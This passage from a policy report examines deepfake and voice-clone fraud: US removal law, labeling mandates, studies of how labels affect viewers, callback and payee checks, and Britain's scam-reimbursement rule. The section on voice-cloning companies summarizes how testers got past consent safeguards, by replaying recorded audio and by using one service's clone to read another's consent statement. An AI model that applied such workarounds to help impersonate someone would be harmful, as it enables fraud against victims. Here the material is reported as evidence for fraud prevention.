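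### Forty-eight hours, for intimate images only

The US removal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is narrower. It covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without the consent of the person shown. The FTC (2026) began enforcing its requirements for platforms on May 19, 2026, a year after the Act became law.

A valid removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement of good-faith belief that the image is nonconsensual, and contact details, according to the law firm Orrick's post *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, though Orrick notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unsettled. Slightly altered copies may escape removal, as they may under the NO FAKES Act's fingerprint rule.

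The FTC began enforcement in May by warning 12 "nudify" services, which generate sexual images from clothed photographs, that they seemed to have no process for removal requests. It gave them 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply. The FTC also opened a complaint site, which its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) describes as a source of evidence for investigations. In September, the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still explained how victims could use the site.

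The Act does not cover most AI impersonation. Mark Carney could use it to demand the removal of a sexual deepfake of himself, but not of a deepfake in which he sells cryptocurrency. Extending the 48-hour rule to fraud would be simple to draft, but its benefit would be limited because a scam advertisement can reach most of its victims within two days.

Critics also object that the Act has no counter-notice process and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. This is a smaller problem for intimate images, because a platform can usually tell whether a picture falls within the law. It would be much more serious for political clips, where the NO FAKES Act raises the same concern.

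On September 24, 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether its impersonation rule should address platforms' ad-optimization practices that may spread scams, Newsroom America reports. Such a rule would apply before anyone complained. Europe has gone beyond requiring the removal of sexual material. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited the use of AI systems to generate such material without consent, according to the law firm Garrigues.

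### What compliance data exist

Most of these duties are too new to judge. Europe's marking rule first applies to most existing generators on December 2, 2026, and California's platforms have until January to comply. The best early evidence for Europe is the number of companies that have signed the code. The European Commission (2026) counts 95 signatories for the toolmakers' section and 192 for the professional users' section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice-cloning company Resemble AI. These signatures are only promises, and Meta's record on C2PA suggests that promises are a poor guide to what platforms do.

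China has the longest record with labeling laws. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 items in a campaign against unlabeled AI content. Officials are enforcing the rule, but nobody has published how much unlabeled content they missed, so the share of fakes that carry a label is unknown.

India's penalty will produce even less data because it involves no fines. A platform that breaks the rules loses its immunity, which matters only when someone sues or prosecutes it over a particular post.

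### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

A label identifies a fake to the audience after someone has made it. A voice-cloning company could act earlier by checking that the speaker agreed, but these laws mostly leave that check to the company. China's earlier rules on synthetic media, from 2023, come closest to requiring it. They require services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to get the person's consent, though a tick box could satisfy that requirement.

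Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, examined six voice-cloning products in *AI Voice Cloning* (2025). Its researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo). These companies only asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice, by ticking a box or something similar. Four of the six also let people open an account with just a name or email address, so investigators would learn little from the company's records.

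Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. Descript required the speaker to record a consent statement. Resemble AI required a user's first clone to come from audio recorded in real time, but the researchers got around this by playing a recording through a computer.

In an earlier test for *Attack of the Voice Clones*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried to make six voice-cloning tools imitate eight politicians, each saying five false statements. It got a convincing clone in 193 of 240 attempts (80%). Three of the tools required a recording of the speaker reading a set statement, but the researchers often passed that check by using a clone from a service with weaker safeguards to read the statement.

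So one careless company can undermine the checks at a careful one. To prevent this, the careful company has to recognize cloned speech, but this kind of passive detection becomes less reliable as clones improve. Checking a person's identity document or holding a live conversation would remain more reliable, but it costs more and drives away customers. The companies may also have tightened their checks since the two studies. ElevenLabs has since announced that it would add Google's watermark, which may help trace a clone but doesn't establish that the speaker agreed to it.

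### What labels do to viewers

A label may not fully undo a deepfake's influence, even when viewers see it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this with deepfakes of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence on their judgments of guilt but did not remove it, even among people who said they believed the warning. The three experiments had only 175, 275 and 223 participants, so they are better evidence that some influence remains than of how much. The people in the videos were also strangers to the participants. Viewers may discount a fake confession more if they already like the politician shown, and less if they dislike the politician.

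In a larger study of text, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than 90% of the people who saw an authorship label believed it, but the label did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

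That result is less worrying than the one on confessions. An argument can be sound whoever wrote it, so a reader may reasonably ignore the label, but a made-up confession is no evidence of guilt, and anyone still influenced by it is making a mistake. The confession experiments are the better guide to how people would respond to a labeled fake conversation about vote-buying.

General warnings work less well than labels on particular items. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis and colleagues (2023) showed people in Britain five videos and told some of them that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% of the warned group picked out the fake and nothing else, and the rest chose at least one genuine video.

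Labels can also change how people treat unlabeled content. The clearest evidence comes from a fact-checking study, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020). More than 1,500 Americans said which news headlines they would share, and in one condition some of the false headlines carried a "false" tag.

| False headlines | Share that participants would consider sharing |
| --- | --- |
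| No tags on any headline | 29.8% |
| Tagged as false | 16.1% |
| Untagged, in a feed where others had tags | 36.2% |

The tag cut sharing of the false items that carried it by almost 14 percentage points and raised sharing of those without it by more than 6. These figures give a rough estimate of how many fakes must be labeled before labels reduce sharing overall. If a fraction *c* of false items is labeled, people would share 16.1*c* + 36.2(1 − *c*) percent of them, which is below the original 29.8% only when *c* is above about 32%.

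In Indicator's March 2026 audit, LinkedIn and Pinterest were well above that threshold, TikTok was close to it and Instagram was far below. The audited posts came from large companies' generators, so the share of all fakes that get labels is probably lower. The threshold is only illustrative, because "false" is a stronger statement than "AI-generated" and people who rarely see labels presumably infer less from a missing one.

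AI labels have had similar but smaller effects in experiments. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered belief in headlines and willingness to share them, whether they were true or false and whether people or AI had written them. The effect was only about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

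*Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff et al., 2025) reports a study of more than 1,300 participants in the United States and Europe. Labeling AI images made participants less likely to believe true claims that came with them, and more likely to believe false claims that came with unlabeled, human-made images. People seem to treat the label as a judgment of whether the claim is true, although it describes only how the image was made. An impersonator can exploit this by using an unlabeled fake, and so can anyone who puts a false caption on a real photograph.

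### Whether labels bind only the honest

Opponents of labeling laws argue that honest people will comply and impersonators won't. The evidence above makes this objection stronger than it first sounds. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are fake and that toolmakers' marks lead to labels on 80 of them. Only 20 of the 920 unlabeled clips are then fake, so the chance that an unlabeled clip is fake falls from 10% to about 2%. A viewer who notices this has good reason to trust unlabeled clips more. Other people's compliance therefore makes the remaining 20 fakes more credible, and most of those come from people who took trouble to avoid a label.

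Supporters reply that marking rules isolate the services that refuse to mark. This argument is weak for individual files, because most genuine recordings carry no mark either, but it is stronger for companies. Once marking is standard, a cloning service that doesn't mark its output stands out, and a regulator, app store or payment processor can cut it off without proving that a customer committed fraud. Investigators also have fewer unlabeled fakes to examine.

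From January 2027, California will bar sites that offer the code or weights of generators for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. The rule applies to open models, which Article 50 largely leaves alone. But it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded, users can still delete the marking step after downloading, and sites outside the state's reach can host the same files.

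Like watermarks, isolation would mostly affect casual impersonators. Removing the unmarked services would leave them with tools that keep a trace, but an organized fraud group would need only a single copy of an open model. Labels also do little for victims on live calls. The Commission's guidelines may exempt real-time content from marking if marking isn't feasible and the people exposed know that the content is synthetic, but impostors hide this from their victims.

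## Checking the person and the payment

Victims on a live call usually have no label to read and no time to run a detector. They can still check who is asking and where the money will go, and even a perfect copy of a face or voice doesn't defeat those checks.

### Calling back on a known number

Out-of-band verification usually means a callback. An employee who gets an unexpected request to pay someone, or to change a supplier's bank details, would do the following:

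1. End the call, or leave the message unanswered.
2. Find the person's number in the company's own directory or supplier file, and check that nobody has changed the entry recently.
3. Dial that number and ask the person to state the amount and the account, instead of reading out the details for approval.
4. Release the payment only if the answers match the request.

The phone number used to check a payment order has to come from the company's own records. Suppose an accountant doubts an order and phones the lawyer named in it. A real lawyer would confirm a real order, and an accomplice would confirm a fake one, so a "yes" should not change the accountant's mind. A finance director reached through the company directory would confirm only a real order. The fake lawyer in the alleged $129 million scheme exploited this difference, as did the fraudsters who supplied every extra face in the Arup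 conference.

Callbacks can fail too, because a criminal who persuades a mobile network to move the director's number to a new SIM card will receive the call. Phoning an assistant or an office line as well makes this much harder. A more common problem is probably that a junior employee doesn't dare question the boss. The company therefore has to forbid exceptions for secrecy or urgency, the excuses fraudsters use.

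Training alone may not make people follow such a rule. The closest large experiment tested training against phishing emails, not cloned voices. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) describes ten simulated campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organization. The failure rates of trained and untrained employees differed by less than two percentage points. Payment software that blocks a transfer until someone records a callback depends less on employees' memory and nerve.

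### Second approvers and passphrases

Two-person approval works if the second approver judges the request separately. Suppose a persuasive call fools one employee in ten. If the second approver is equally gullible but checks independently, the fraud gets past both one time in a hundred. If the second approver joins the same call, or signs because a colleague vouches for the request, the rate stays close to one in ten.

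Families rarely have a second approver, but they can agree on a passphrase in person. The person who receives an alarming call should ask for the phrase and never say it first, because an impostor could then use it on another relative. People may forget a phrase they never use, so calling the relative's saved number is a good alternative. A shared phrase is weaker in a company because many people would know it.

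### Payee names and payment delays

A payee-name check compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, warns the customer of a mismatch before the money leaves. It catches a fraudster who claims to be a known supplier but gives an account in a stranger's name, unless the fraudster also supplies that name and explains it with a story about a new subsidiary. As with phone numbers, the name should come from the company's own records.

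UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) explains that these checks help when a customer means to pay a genuine firm and a criminal redirects the money. They help much less with a fake investment, because the customer already believes in the payee. The British figures fit this explanation. Losses to criminals posing as bank staff or police fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and losses to those posing as bosses fell from £11.6 million in 2023 to £5.6 million in 2025. But investment scam losses doubled between 2023 and 2025, to £221.5 million.

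Voice cloning became much cheaper and better during those years, so the fall in the first two categories is encouraging. But the year's total for fake bosses comes from only 197 cases, and a single loss the size of Arup's £20 million would be more than three times that total.

Delays give the victim time to reconsider or ask someone. Since October 30, 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when a customer seems to be paying a criminal. UK Finance credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls and £58.8 million in prevented losses in 2025. But only 6% of the money customers sent to criminals that year left through branches, while 52% left through mobile apps.

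Some victims keep insisting that the payment is genuine. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have been able to order banks to restrict such a person's account, which protects savings but takes away some of the customer's freedom.

### What phone networks certify

Caller authentication addresses a different weakness, the ease of faking the number that appears on a phone. The American system is called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement about the number to the call, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. Evans, in *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls*, defines three levels:

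| Level | What the phone company certifies |
| --- | --- |
| A (full) | It has authenticated the caller, who is authorized to use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows where the call started, but not whether the caller may use this number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where it received the call from |

Every level describes the number or the route, not the speaker, so a fraudster who rents a number properly can get an A and then talk in a cloned voice. The system also depends on phone companies being honest and careful. Lingo Telecom gave the fake Biden calls an A even though the caller ID belonged to someone else, and later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

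The FCC (2023) has acknowledged that caller ID authentication depends on broad adoption by phone companies to succeed. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2025), a company that hires someone else to sign its calls must still choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. In 2026 the FCC took up stricter criteria for each level. But the system covers ordinary phone calls, so it would not have helped against the Signal messages from the fake Rubio or the Arup video conference. A callback doesn't depend on the system, because faking a caller ID doesn't change where an outgoing call goes.

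Some banks also check the customer's voice. UK Finance calls voice-recognition software an effective tool in telephone banking, where fraud losses fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million. It adds that fewer people now bank by phone. Tang and Groh expected a typical voice-recognition system to accept cloned voices, so the low losses may mean only that criminals have easier targets.

### The ruling on AI voices in robocalls

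The FCC ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 statute, effective immediately. Robocalls with AI voices remain legal within the limits that apply to other artificial voices, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although the headline of the FCC's press release (2024) says the agency made them illegal. Telemarketers, for example, need the recipient's prior written consent. The limits also apply when a live person controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

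A fraudster who calls a parent's cell phone and speaks in their daughter's cloned voice would therefore probably break this law as well as the fraud laws. The ruling does little to deter someone already committing a serious crime. It is more useful against identifiable businesses that make automated calls, because state attorneys general can sue them without proving fraud.

### Britain's reimbursement rule

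The rules on who bears the loss provide the best evidence on payment defenses. In the type of fraud at issue, called authorized push payment (APP) fraud, the victim is tricked into making the transfer. Since October 7, 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers, very small businesses and charities for it. The bank that sent the money and the bank that received it each pay half. The main limits are:

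- The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank may deduct up to £100.
- The customer must claim within 13 months.
- Banks can refuse customers who did not take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that contributed to the loss.
- International transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts fall outside the rule.

A company as large as Arup would get nothing under it, and neither would someone who sent money to a crypto exchange after seeing a fake Mark Carney.

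The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims recovered 88% of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, between the start of the rule and March 2026. That percentage leaves out claims that banks judged ineligible. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, measured reimbursement as a share of all reported losses and found a rise from 54% to 65%. Rates still ranged from 21% to 94% across banks, although differences in record-keeping explain part of that range.

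### Did losses fall?

Frontier found that losses through Faster Payments, Britain's main instant transfer system, were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a drop equivalent to £73 million a year. Scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. Meanwhile, UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025. The figures in this table come from UK Finance's annual report and, for 2026, from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). They cover all APP fraud, whether or not the criminals used AI.

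| Claims closed in | Losses | Cases | Share returned to victims | Losses to investment scams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | £459.7m | 232,427 | 62% | £107.8m |
| 2024 | £484.0m | 231,474 | 56% | £158.1m |
| 2025 | £576.4m | 248,070 | 61% | £221.5m |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | 65% | £126.3m |

The two sources disagree mainly because they date a fraud differently. UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim, while Frontier uses the date the victim paid. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of the cases closed in 2025 probably began before the rule took effect. Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, so its estimate misses the slowest cases. UK Finance objected that data based on payment dates give an incomplete picture.

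Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figures show losses of £352 million in 2023, £326 million in 2024 and £355 million in 2025, so slow investment claims can explain nearly all of the rise in total losses since 2023. But the other losses were no lower in 2025 than in 2023, and they were £190 million in the first half of 2026 alone. These totals don't contradict Frontier, because they include international and business payments that the rule doesn't cover, and Frontier's data end in September 2025, before the latest increase. But they suggest that the rule has not reduced fraud as a whole.

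### How much of the fall the rule explains

The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and relied on differences between firms. Receiving banks had paid almost nothing before, so the rule gave the most careless of them a strong new reason to act. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut them by 23% at most. This is good evidence that liability changed behavior. Part of the pattern is probably chance, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have better ones in the next, but chance alone is unlikely to explain falls that large.

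The reimbursement rule may not be the only cause of the drop in losses. Losses were already down 18% in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). Banks may have been preparing for the rule, or fraud may have been falling anyway. The power to delay payments also took effect in the same month as the rule. In Australia, reported scam losses fell by a similar proportion, about a quarter, in 2024 without any reimbursement requirement.

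Changes in reporting seem a smaller problem. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and Frontier found no sign that victims had become more likely to claim.

Criminals have probably moved some of their activity to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international APP fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Crypto fraud was already growing before the rule, and nobody knows how much of either increase the rule caused.

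Frontier estimates that the rule costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year and has a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and if slowly reported scams fell as much as the others, the net result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still expects a net benefit, because AI tools and online payments would probably have increased fraud without the rule. That is plausible, but it assumes a trend that nobody has measured.

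### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Seers reported for Reuters in June 2026 that Britain was still the only country that required reimbursement for APP fraud. Other governments have divided the responsibility differently.

| Place | Who can have to pay | Would it cover a transfer ordered by a fake boss? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Only for consumers, very small firms and charities | In force since October 2024 |
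| Singapore | The bank, then the phone company, if it failed a listed duty | No, because the victim authorized it | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies or platforms that failed their duties | Possibly, if a failure contributed and the firm is small | Law since February 2025; duties depend on designating each sector |
| European Union | Banks, and platforms that ignored a warning | No, unless the fraudster posed as the customer's bank | Agreed in November 2025; refund duties not yet applicable |

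Singapore's framework covers phishing, in which a criminal uses a fake website or message to get someone's login details and then takes their money. It gives the bank and the phone company specific tasks, such as sending alerts for outgoing payments or blocking suspicious texts. If both did their jobs, the customer bears the loss. This gives the companies a reason to prevent fraud without making them cover every loss, but it doesn't protect a parent who willingly sends money to a scammer using a cloned voice.

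Australia's Scams Prevention Framework imposes duties on banks, phone companies and some online platforms, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation when a business has failed in its duties, but they don't get automatic refunds.

The EU's planned payment services regulation would make a platform repay a bank that had refunded a customer, if the platform had left the fraudulent content online after being told about it. In Britain, only financial firms have to reimburse victims, although 58% of the APP cases reported in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through phone networks.

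### What the checks cost

Calling back to check 400 payments a year, at ten minutes each, takes a company about 67 hours, or £2,000 at £30 an hour. The average fake-boss fraud in Britain cost £28,000, so the callbacks would pay for themselves only if they prevented one such fraud about every 14 years. Most firms face a lower risk than that, so it makes more sense to call back only on large payments, new payees and changed bank details, which also catches fake invoices.

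Banks' checks also inconvenience honest customers. Frontier found that firms mostly target riskier payments, such as crypto and international transfers, and that the use of Faster Payments has kept growing. It could not estimate the cost of delaying genuine payments. Smaller payment firms may also struggle to afford reimbursements, and one firm's extra reimbursement costs were 2.6% of its revenue.

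Critics of reimbursement also worry that insured customers will become careless. Banks have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the PSR sees no sign of significantly less caution. The low rejection rate is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier that the standard is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. False claims seem rare, at 0.5% of claims by value, though some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove.

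The effect on vulnerable people is harder to assess. The rule protects them more than other customers, which gives banks a financial reason to restrict their payments or avoid them as customers. Frontier lists greater difficulty getting banking services among the costs it could not measure. Firms identified between 2% and 38% of claimants as vulnerable, so a person's extra protection depends partly on their bank.

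### Harm without a payment

All these rules depend on a payment that someone can stop or refund, so they don't help when an impostor asks for confidential information or a job. A callback would still work in those cases if the person receiving the request makes one.

Unlike a fake payment order, a fake recording of a school principal or a candidate contains no request to its audience. A reporter can call the person on a known number, but a politician, unlike a finance director confirming a payment order, has a strong reason to disown a genuine recording if it is embarrassing. The reporter will hear a denial whether the recording is real or fake, and so has to look for other evidence, such as where it came from or who else was in the room. Meanwhile the clip keeps spreading, and a lost reputation or vote can't be recovered the way a bank can sometimes recover a payment.
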